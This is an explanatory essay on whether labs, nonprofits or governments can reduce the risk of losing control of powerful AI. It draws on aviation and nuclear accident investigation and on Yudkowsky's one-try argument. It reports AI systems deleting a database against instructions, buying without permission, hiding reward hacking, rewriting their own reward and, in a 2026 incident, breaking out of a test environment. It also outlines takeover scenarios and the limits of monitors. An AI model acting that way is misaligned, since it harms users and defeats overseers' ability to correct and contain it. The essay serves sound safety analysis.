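# Can AI labs, nonprofits or governments answer the fear of losing control of very powerful AI?

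## What loss of control means and what an answer would require

AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It can range from an operator losing control of a program for an afternoon to humanity losing control permanently. Most of the fear concerns frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time, and the superintelligence that may follow them, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess, and California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the incidents that companies must report.

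The fear starts with how companies build these systems. Developers don't write a modern model's behaviour line by line. They give it tasks, score its attempts and adjust it towards whatever scored well, and the result sometimes differs from what they wanted. A model may get a high score in a way its designers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. More generally, its goals may not match those of its developers and users, a problem called misalignment. The effort to avoid it is called alignment. An agent, a model that takes actions on computers over many steps with little human direction, can act on such a mismatch. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and holds more resources, so a capable system might resist shutdown without any hostility to people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate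 Humanity?*, accept this only as a conditional argument. They grant that power might help a system reach its goal, but not that every capable AI must therefore seek power.

Misuse by people is a different problem from loss of control. A criminal who gets a model to write malware still controls it, and the danger comes from the criminal. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, want regulators to analyse the two problems separately because the remedies differ. For example, screening customers does nothing about a model that misbehaves on its own. The problems do overlap in places, since a model's ability to persuade people or copy itself to other computers would help both a human attacker and a runaway system.

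Control can also be lost gradually, without malice or rebellion. People hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, or because its advice is usually good, until nobody can follow the reasoning well enough to object. Uuk and colleagues set this passive kind aside and study the active kind, in which a system works around its overseers. Most of the public argument is also about the active kind. Julian Gewirtz, a historian who worked on China at the US National Security Council, says that when Chinese sources warn of loss of control, they also mean the Communist Party's loss of political control. His interview appears in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a page of recent work from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

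### Degrees of lost control

Whether loss of control has already happened depends on which official definition is used. The EU code describes risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers a model that cheats on a test today. The International AI Safety Report, a survey by an international panel of experts, reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". No system on the market in 2025 came close to that.

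Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried to define loss of control from the scenarios people describe when they use the phrase. In 130 works, they found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for the researchers to estimate its economic cost. They ranked those 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic cost as a proxy for both, and arrived at three degrees of loss of control.

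Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience that people can easily contain. In one case, a coding system deleted a company's entire production database although its user had told it to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator was told only to find the cheapest option but bought it without asking. Stix and colleagues set the upper limit of this category at about $1.4 billion in losses, a figure they adapt from the threshold at which the US Department of Homeland Security counts a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. They prefer not to call anything below that limit loss of control.

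Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In a scenario that Kalra and Boudreaux published in 2025, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Eight of the 12 priced scenarios fall in this middle category.

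Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be. Human extinction is the example, and it accounts for the other four.

The vocabulary is useful, though the graph behind it holds less information than it seems to. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so the two can't vary independently on their chart, as they could in practice. An AI system that had quietly taken complete control of one company's computers, but had so far broken nothing, would count as a deviation however firm its control. The researchers come close to this point when they call loss of control a creeping problem whose start may be impossible to date, and when they allow that some small deviations may be early signs of something worse.

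Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that the literature describes what it would be like to lose control without first saying what it is to have it. They define control as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". Power over things is not enough, on this view, because a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry after a good harvest. Someone in control must be able to set goals and revise them. They also need a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, known in control theory as requisite variety. If they work through other people or machines, the goals of those people or machines must agree well enough with their own.

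Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption alone could put their goals out of reach. They could also keep control of what they care about without commanding every AI system directly. And they can lose it to systems far below superintelligence; Chin and colleagues say the potential for that has existed for a long time. The definition is too wide for the present question because it would count a paralysed committee as having lost control, whereas AI researchers are alarmed by a system that keeps people from taking control back. Still, two parts of the analysis are useful. The first is that control always belongs to somebody, so a company may firmly control its model while the public controls neither the company nor the model. The second is the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which shows where an institution can fail. A regulator that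 cannot see into a lab fails at sensing, and one that can see but has no power to order a halt fails at intervening.

### Guarantee or reduction

The claim that nobody can answer the fear mixes a modest claim, that no institution can guarantee safety, with a much stronger one, that no institution can usefully reduce the risk.

Few people dispute the modest claim that nobody can currently guarantee control of very powerful AI. Stix and colleagues argue that even a complete solution to alignment would leave ordinary malfunctions, which nobody can rule out in advance. They think that once advanced systems have enough access and ability to do great harm, a society can at best hold off the danger indefinitely. The founder of Resolution, a new research nonprofit, told Tom Reed (2026) in an interview that the leading companies have broadly similar plans for keeping superintelligence under control.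 He thinks these plans could work, but he is alarmed that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

None of this establishes the bold claim. The Apollo researchers who expect no guarantee also recommend keeping AI out of some high-stakes settings, giving each system only the tools and permissions its task requires, monitoring it closely, and writing emergency plans that are easy to carry out. Each of these could make a disaster less likely while leaving it possible. Sienicki and Sienicki describe pathways to catastrophe, each of which needs a series of things to go wrong. Blocking any essential step lowers the risk along that pathway, though others may stay open. To establish the bold claim, someone would have to show that all the barriers fail.

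A partial safeguard lowers the chance of harm, and when the harm is recoverable, engineers can also learn from each failure what to fix. Halving the chance of a permanent catastrophe would still be very valuable, but if the catastrophe happened anyway, nobody could improve the safeguard afterwards and try again.

### Four jobs, three gaps

Institutions can act on the risk at four points. They can prevent a loss of control by training systems to do what people intend, testing them before use, restricting what they can reach, or declining to build them. If prevention fails, they can detect the loss of control. They can stop it, which requires halting both the system and any process it has set going. And they can recover by repairing the damage and restoring people's authority over their own affairs. Stix and colleagues compare stopping to catching a cascade of dominoes in mid-fall, and recovery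 to standing the fallen ones up again.

Sienicki and Sienicki list the barriers that would have to fail for a full catastrophe to occur, which are alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and preservation or recovery. These match the jobs above fairly well. They warn against treating the barriers as independent, because the same institutions and infrastructure may support several of them and preparations for recovery have to begin before the failure. They also express the overall problem as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is the consequential things AI systems can do at time t and C_control is society's combined capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. The trend alone doesn't show whether the situation is safe, because the gap may widen while the margin is still ample or hold steady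 at a level that is already dangerous. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula can help organise questions but cannot produce a number.

A body that fails at one of the jobs may lack the technical know-how, the incentive or the authority, and each problem needs a different remedy. Legislators can grant authority and can change incentives with fines or liability, but they cannot create a missing technique by passing a law. The shortage of know-how affects everybody. In an interview published as BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026), the researcher Paul Christiano told reporters, "We are not very good at directing the AI systems we create."

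Three kinds of body might do the work.

Labs are the companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They hold the models, the computers and most of the expertise, and they can halt a training run without asking anyone. But they have an incentive not to slow down, because a lab that does loses ground to rivals.

Nonprofits do research, test models from outside and campaign. They have no product to sell and usually no power. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic with data that almost no outsider had seen, and Anthropic then redacted much of the report, 80,000 Hours recounts. Nonprofits don't have the missing technique either. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on a new theoretical approach to alignment. BetaKit reports that he puts the approach's chance of success closer to 10 percent than to 50.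 The OpenAI Foundation is unusual among nonprofits because its Safety and Security Committee governs safety practice across a lab.

Governments can compel companies to act, but they mostly lack staff and expertise. The American government's centre for testing AI, CAISI, runs on about $15 million a year; Britain spends about 50 times as much relative to the size of its economy, according to the 80,000 Hours host Rob Wiblin. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs grants for AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says of advanced AI that "most of the institutions that need to exist don't exist."

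### How far informed opinion differs

Few people have seen the problem from as many sides as Christiano. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and made ChatGPT possible. He was head of safety at CAISI from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. He runs his nonprofit and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, speaking only for himself.

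Christiano said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would fare like a private citizen against the US military. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes for much better odds because he does not expect the world to take the fastest route, but he called the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) left out the condition about how developers build AI and gave the coin flip as his estimate for the coming years in general. The condition matters because his estimate falls when people act differently, which is incompatible with the claim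 that nobody can reduce the risk.

Christiano says he has no quantitative model or set of comparable past events behind the number, and that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion. In an interview the same month, quoted in thezvi's (2026) blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. In 2023 he gave a 10–20% chance of a takeover that leaves many or most people dead, according to Stiripesurse.ro's *Viitorul nu sună prea bine*. These figures describe different events under different conditions, so they do not show a trend. He does say that AI has moved far faster than he expected.

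He argues that training rewards high scores, and that models increasingly cheat to get them and then hide the cheating. Developers who penalise cheating sometimes get cleverer cheating. He thinks the July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, followed most of the steps of a takeover attempt, without the ambition. He asks what would happen if the AI systems of 2028 failed in the same way. In the scenario El Diario de Sonora reports, a system seizes one company, spreads across the internet, absorbs others, recruits human allies and snowballs. He attributes the speed to automated AI research, in which AI does the work of building better AI. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that mathematics progressed more in October 2026 than in the previous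 decade, and his question of what would follow if machine learning did the same. He doubts current defences, in which weaker models supervise stronger ones or monitors read a model's written reasoning, because nobody has shown that they will keep working. He also thinks labs' risk assessment is probably too immature for them to notice trouble in time, and he would slow development now.

The fear of losing control depends heavily on the claim that one bad incident would snowball. thezvi, who largely shares the alarm, thinks many people probably don't believe this step, and lists ways things could turn out better: the system gets its reward and stops there, or people notice before the damage is irreversible.

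Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* (2026) reports a wide range of views among other experts. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests safety, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosts the lectures, considers 10% not unreasonable. Gary Marcus, a researcher and long-standing critic of the industry, expects AI to worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible near-term route to extinction.

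The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues seems at first to count against the higher numbers. Its lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on AI risk for years, so there is no obvious motive to play down the danger. The team drew eight properties from published accounts of how control might fail, then chose 19 influential experimental studies that bear on them. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would carry over to the real world. They settled differences by majority vote and used fixed rules to turn the ratings into grades. The team then checked how the grades would change if the raters were stricter or more generous.

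| Property | What it means | Grade | Strict to generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and pursuing goals without supervision | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself to other machines and keeping the copies running | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
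| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Scoring well by an unintended route | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
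| Strategic deception | Inducing false beliefs to get a result | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability, so it does not mean unlikely. The most common fault in the experiments was artificial conditions. For instance, many deception experiments heavily prompted the model to deceive, so they show what a model can do under instruction better than what it would do unprompted. In one experiment on reward hacking, models that had learned to game simple tasks went on to rewrite their own reward in under 1% of cases, and further training did not remove the behaviour.

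The review's evidence is also older than its publication date suggests. Its search for studies ended in August 2025, and the models it covers were released by the middle of that year. According to El Diario de Sonora, the July 2026 agents broke into another company's site to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. That account is hard to reconcile with the review's grade against situational awareness, and it is some evidence that reward hacking occurs without being staged.

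The review and the lectures conflict less than their headlines suggest. Christiano is forecasting systems that do not yet exist, from a trend and a mechanism, while Uuk and colleagues are grading experiments on systems already superseded. They say that weak grades do not refute the theoretical case or justify inaction. The two sources disagree about urgency. The review recommends sustained spending on better tests, and warns regulators against short-term alarm and against diverting effort from risks with firmer evidence. That advice assumes there is time for the evidence to improve. But the reviewers themselves say that evidence on the most dangerous properties may never improve much, because no responsible researcher can run a fully realistic test. They add that monitoring after release cannot be relied on to supply the missing evidence, because the worst incidents may be ones that nobody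 detects or recovers from.

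## How aviation and nuclear power learned from accidents

Engineers cannot foresee every fault in a dangerous technology, so they usually make it safer by building it, finding out why it fails and changing the design. Whether this method can work for very powerful AI depends on what made it work elsewhere. Commercial aviation has the most developed version. In nuclear technology, people learned from two famous accidents, in 1954 and 1979, in very different ways.

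### From a crash to a rule

National rules require an airline that loses an aircraft to report the accident. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the country where the crash happened must then notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft. Those countries may send representatives and advisers to the investigation. A country that lost citizens may send an expert, who can visit the scene and see the facts that investigators release, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

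Investigators then look for the two flight recorders. One stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the position of the controls, and the other stores the sound in the cockpit. Their casings can survive a violent impact, fire and deep water. The crew are often dead and the wreckage is often hard to interpret, so the recorders may hold the only record of the last minutes. Nobody could have shaped that record afterwards to defend themselves.

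The investigators work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer. Each country must have an investigating authority independent of its aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. Investigators must be independent of the regulator because it is part of the safety chain, as Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Investigating aircraft accidents, incidents* explains, and it may have approved whatever failed. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates. Investigators aim only to prevent future accidents and do not assign blame or legal liability, which makes it easier for pilots, mechanics and engineers to tell them the truth.

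Annex 13 also calls for a preliminary report with the known facts within 30 days and a public final report within 12 months. If the final report is late, the investigators must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

The investigators can only recommend changes, and a regulator makes them binding. The FAA, for instance, can issue an airworthiness directive, which forbids owners to fly an aircraft of the affected type until they have made the repair or change it describes. Airlines fly hundreds or thousands of nearly identical aircraft, so a single directive can remove a fault from all of them.

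The last part of the system deals with accidents that almost happened. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the American government opened a confidential reporting system, run by NASA because NASA has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

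Flying has become far safer. A Boeing executive said fatal accidents had fallen by nearly 80% over 20 years, FlightGlobal (2023) reported. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025. The figure for 2012–2016 was one per 3.5 million, according to Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* (2026), so the rate fell by more than a third in about a decade. The yearly rate varies because there are so few fatal accidents that a single crash changes it. IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, one more than in 2024, and deaths on board rose from 244 to 394, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, uses different criteria and counted four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten, according to Human Progress' *Global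 airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025*.

Accident investigation is only part of the reason flying became safer. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* also credits the new technology in each generation of aircraft. Some of that technology came out of crashes too. After the TWA accident, the FAA began to require devices that warn crews when they are getting close to the ground.

Aviation can also fail to learn from one accident in time to prevent the next. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia with 189 people on board after a false reading from one sensor caused flight-control software to push its nose down repeatedly. Within days the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, and investigators published a preliminary report within a month, but regulators let the 737 MAX keep flying. In March 2019 the same software brought down a second one in Ethiopia, killing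 157. Politics can block learning too. After several accidents with suspected links to deliberate interference, some governments ended investigations or handed them to other bodies, so final reports came late or not at all, according to ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest*. ICAO responded in 2026 by amending Annex 13, its standards for accident investigation.

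### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. The excess alone was about 600 times the Hiroshima explosion (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). The designers had counted on the lithium-6 in the bomb to produce tritium, a fuel for the fusion reaction, and had assumed that the lithium-7 would do nothing, but it produced tritium too.

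The designers learned the physics from a single explosion and could allow for it in later bombs, but the explosion also harmed other people. Its fallout reached inhabited islands in the Marshalls and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose radio operator died that September. Nielsen counts more than a thousand people with serious radiation exposure and says the number of deaths remains in dispute. American officials at first played down the exposure, and its seriousness became widely known only after the boat returned to port with a sick crew. The outcry added to a campaign against atmospheric testing, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed by treaty to stop such tests.

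Before the first atomic test in 1945, American physicists had to consider whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, a question no test could safely settle. According to The Hastings Center's *Oppenheimer's Nuclear Value Judgment Wasn't the First*, they had to weigh a small chance of error against an immense harm, while also fearing that Nazi Germany was building a bomb of its own. In 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the air, and correctly concluded that it could not. A test could correct the Bravo designers' mistake about lithium, but a test that exposed a mistake about nitrogen would have killed everyone.

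### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent, but the operators took this to mean the valve was shut. Thinking the system held too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

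The containment building around the reactor kept in most of the radioactive material. In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) put the average dose to residents within fifty miles at less than 1% of their annual dose from natural background radiation. In terms of safety, they compared the accident to a car accident. It was a financial disaster for the utility. The cleanup lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. The accident exposed bad management and errors in design, maintenance and operation.

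It also showed that the industry had already failed to learn from a warning shot, a harmful but recoverable incident that shows a worse one is possible. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and they caught the mistake in time. An engineer at the company that made both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

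American nuclear utilities responded in December 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body through which they inspect one another. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each site, watch people work and grade the plant. Chief executives learn how they compare with their peers, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. The institute also collects reports of mishaps and sends the lessons to every operator, which nobody did after the Davis-Besse incident.

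The utilities had a strong incentive to take part, since another meltdown at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. The institute's grades stay confidential, so outsiders can't check them as they can check a crash report. The institute also can't legally close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can, and that threat reinforced the peer pressure. No American power reactor has melted down since, though tighter federal rules are part of the reason.

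### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Four days after the Three Mile Island accident, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote a letter arguing that it gave no reason to abandon trial and error. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) accused his opponents of demanding that nobody try anything without a guarantee against mistakes, a test the steam engine would have failed. He argued that first models are rarely reliable and later generations inherit the corrections, so a society that runs fewer trials leaves more of its errors uncorrected.

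Nine years later, Wildavsky expanded the argument into a book, *Searching for Safety* (1988), which compares two strategies. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, usually through a central authority. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest" (quoted in Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*). He thought modern societies spent too much on anticipation.

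One of his reasons is that the dangers people can imagine far outnumber the real ones, and nobody can reliably tell them apart beforehand. Guarding against the wrong ones uses up money and attention that a society will need when an unexpected danger arrives. Another reason is that benefits and harms come from the same things, so a ban on a new drug or machine also blocks whatever protection it would have given. He also thought resources matter more than foresight. A 1971 earthquake in Los Angeles killed few people, while a slightly weaker one the next year in Managua, a much poorer city, killed thousands. In *Risk and Safety*, a later encyclopedia article, Wildavsky and Wildavsky write that anticipating a harm requires knowing what it will be, how probable it is and what remedy would work without making things worse, and that this is often impossible.

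His theory also includes what he called the rule of sacrifice. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, explains that under this rule a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. When one airline goes bankrupt or one drug trial goes badly, for example, the others adapt. This works only if the failures stay separate, and Short adds that complex systems with closely linked parts are prone to failures that spread.

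Wildavsky did make an exception for catastrophic errors, though he described it differently over time. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if a society believed its situation was so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe, it would have to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky would guard in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous evils, and he would limit nuclear power if it threatened to dominate the energy supply. By 1988 he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he preferred anticipation only where people could predict the danger well and knew what to do about it, according to Short.

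For very powerful AI, these limits support opposite approaches. A permanent loss of control is the kind of difficulty that people should anticipate, according to the 1978 passage. But nobody can predict well how it would happen or knows a reliable remedy, and on the 1988 test this ignorance favours resilience. The 1978 limit fits the case better, because resilience means recovering, and ignorance about a disaster doesn't make it recoverable. That ignorance will also make anticipation unreliable, though. The rule of sacrifice suggests allowing trials whose failures would stay within one part of the system and refusing those that could bring down the whole system.

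Wildavsky argued in the letter against extra caution about the worst outcomes. He said a proper risk assessment already weighs each outcome by how bad it is, so adding caution just brings in the assessor's preferences. His argument works for ordinary accidents. For an irreversible one, the assessment must also count the loss of every later chance to correct mistakes. An assessor who works from past accidents can easily leave that out, because people could still correct mistakes after those accidents.

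Wildavsky's reviewers found other weaknesses. Short objected that the people harmed by a trial are often not those who gain from it, as with nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands. He also doubted that companies' short-term interests usually favour the kind of trial and error that makes people safer. Katzman's (1988) review, also titled *Searching for Safety*, was largely favourable. He recommended anticipation for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and a general capacity to respond for unfamiliar ones. That leaves no good strategy for the hardest case, a technology that is both unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, apply Wildavsky's approach to emerging technologies, including AI, and concede that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible.

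### Four conditions for learning

These cases suggest four conditions for learning from mistakes. Someone must notice the failure, it must be survivable, someone free to publish must investigate it, and the next case must resemble it.

An air crash is obvious, but many failures are hard to notice. Morone and Woodhouse note that persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some 25 years to accumulate, and that evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. They also count more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use in the United States, too many for anyone to watch closely. AI adds another difficulty, since a model that has learned to hide its cheating can make its own failures harder to find.

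Whether an accident is survivable depends on who has to learn from it. The passengers on a crashed airliner may all die, but the industry survives and corrects the fault. At Three Mile Island, people had put a strong building around the reactor in case the core failed, and this anticipation allowed the operators to learn from their mistake. Wildavsky's two strategies, anticipation and resilience, therefore depend on each other more than his argument suggests. Marchant and Stevens include kill switches among their tools for resilience, but a kill switch also has to be in place and working before anything goes wrong. In a loss of control, the AI system itself may keep people from using the switch.

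The third condition matters because a lesson helps only if it reaches whoever faces the problem next. The Bravo designers understood their mistake, but secrecy kept the people downwind from judging the risk of further tests. The nuclear institute can work without publishing its grades because every American operator belongs to it. Governments can meet this condition by law, as they did for aviation, and some people now want an investigator like aviation's for AI incidents.

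Learning from accidents depends on the next case resembling the last, which no law can ensure. Aviation comes closest to meeting that condition because a repair that works on one aircraft works on every other aircraft of its type. Lessons from the Davis-Besse incident could have helped the operators at Three Mile Island because the two plants had similar reactors, but the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had a very different design. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so a safeguard that worked on the old model may not work on the new one. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, accepts that responding to problems as they arise has worked for thousands of innovations, but he expects it to fail if AI's abilities grow faster than institutions can adapt. An AI lab will usually have replaced the model that failed within the 12 months that Annex 13 gives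 investigators for a final report.

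## The argument that superintelligence allows only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and has warned about artificial superintelligence (ASI) for more than twenty years. In his 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he argues that people won't be able to learn from accidents how to control it, as they learned to fly safely, because nobody would survive the decisive failure and no earlier failure would resemble it closely enough.

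Developers can safely experiment only on AI systems that couldn't kill everyone if the experiment went badly. Yudkowsky expects that somebody will eventually run a system that could kill everyone. Whatever developers learned from the weaker systems then has to work on the stronger one, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

### What makes a try critical

A try is critical if failing at it prevents any further attempt. An engineer whose toaster catches fire can build another, but a country that loses a war for its survival can't try again. Yudkowsky applies the word to whole projects, even if parts of them can be retried. A start-up can test many shoe designs but usually gets one chance to become a successful company before its money runs out. France could lose battles without losing a war against Germany, but it still had only one chance at the war. By the same reasoning,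 a long run of weaker models that did no lasting harm would not make the first attempt at superintelligence any less critical.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that critical tries are common and mostly harmless. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making one, because the water could contain a deadly poison. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. The word "critical" describes how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is, so Yudkowsky needs a separate reason to expect failure.

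Carlsmith places the critical moment at the point where AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to disempower all of humanity if it tried. From then on, people are safe only because AI chooses not to disempower them, rather than because it can't. They may not notice when AI reaches this point, and getting past it safely once doesn't ensure lasting safety, since a more capable system may come next.

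One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that extinction is always irreversible, so calling AI a one-try problem adds nothing to calling it an extinction risk. Another reader answered that a try is critical when the attempt itself is likely to prevent later ones. An approaching asteroid sets a time limit, but a space agency with enough warning could send a second mission if the first missed. A superintelligence that had escaped control could stop people from building a better-behaved one.

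Yudkowsky's argument works only if the critical try is also a first try, and novelty is a matter of degree. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, explained this in a comment on the essay. The first rocket to leave the atmosphere meets conditions that no earlier rocket met. After ten identical capsules have carried astronauts to the space station and back, the eleventh flight could still kill its crew, but hardly anything about it is new.

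### Three failures after careful preparation

NASA's Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years. No technician could visit it, so its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, controllers sent an update to protect the ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA never regained contact, so it could not correct the mistake. Yudkowsky compares the radio link to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up without making it weightless. The lander was always out of reach, and the link compensated for that only while it worked.

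Viking is an odd example of failure, since the lander had by then far outlived the 90 days NASA planned for, but it is a good example of a repair mechanism that could break itself. AI developers also rely on being able to retrain a model or shut it down, and a failure that disabled those controls would also remove the means of fixing it. One reader asked why nobody had caught the Viking mistake by testing the update on a replica on Earth. Another replied that controllers were short of time, because the lander would have been lost for good if its battery had run flat.

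NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Small amounts of fuel and oxidiser had probably leaked past valves during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded as the spacecraft prepared its engine for arrival. NASA had experience from earlier probes, knew the relevant physics almost perfectly and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but none of its tests had reproduced eleven months of weightlessness in a vacuum. The investigators also faulted the project for relying too heavily on hardware and procedures that had worked on missions near Earth.

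Yudkowsky uses this case against people who say that superintelligence won't be new because developers will have studied its predecessors. He agrees that NASA's earlier learning was valuable, since it brought the probe within three days of its goal, which no medieval alchemist could have done. But he says NASA still "had not learned enough" to get a new probe all the way there. He also admits that the loss was critical only for the mission and the people who had staked their careers on it, and that it killed no one.

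France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929. Its generals had studied the First World War, in which the forts would have served them very well. They thought a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster, with enough air cover to keep French bombers away, and France fell.

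A commenter corrected this history by quoting the military historian Bret Devereaux. France had built the line to push any German attack north into the Low Countries, where its army could fight it head on. The line did that, but the army lost the battle. The correction probably makes the example more useful, because one safeguard worked as intended and the plan that depended on it still failed, in a place the French had already identified as a danger in war games.

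Another commenter noticed that the German plan was also a single try, and it succeeded. A project with only one attempt can still succeed, depending on how hard it is and how well the preparation matched that difficulty. The French got their country back in 1944 because allies outside the occupied territory could still fight, but there would be no such allies after a permanent worldwide loss of control.

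### Learning something and learning enough

Yudkowsky argues that people can't learn enough from earlier AI systems, and he complains that critics keep answering a different claim, that people can learn nothing from them. Lending someone ten dollars reveals something about their honesty, but it is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because they can work out which sum is worth stealing. An AI system that reasons well will likewise know that it can't yet overpower anyone, and it may behave accordingly. An experiment is safe because the system lacks that power, and for the same reason it differs from the real case.

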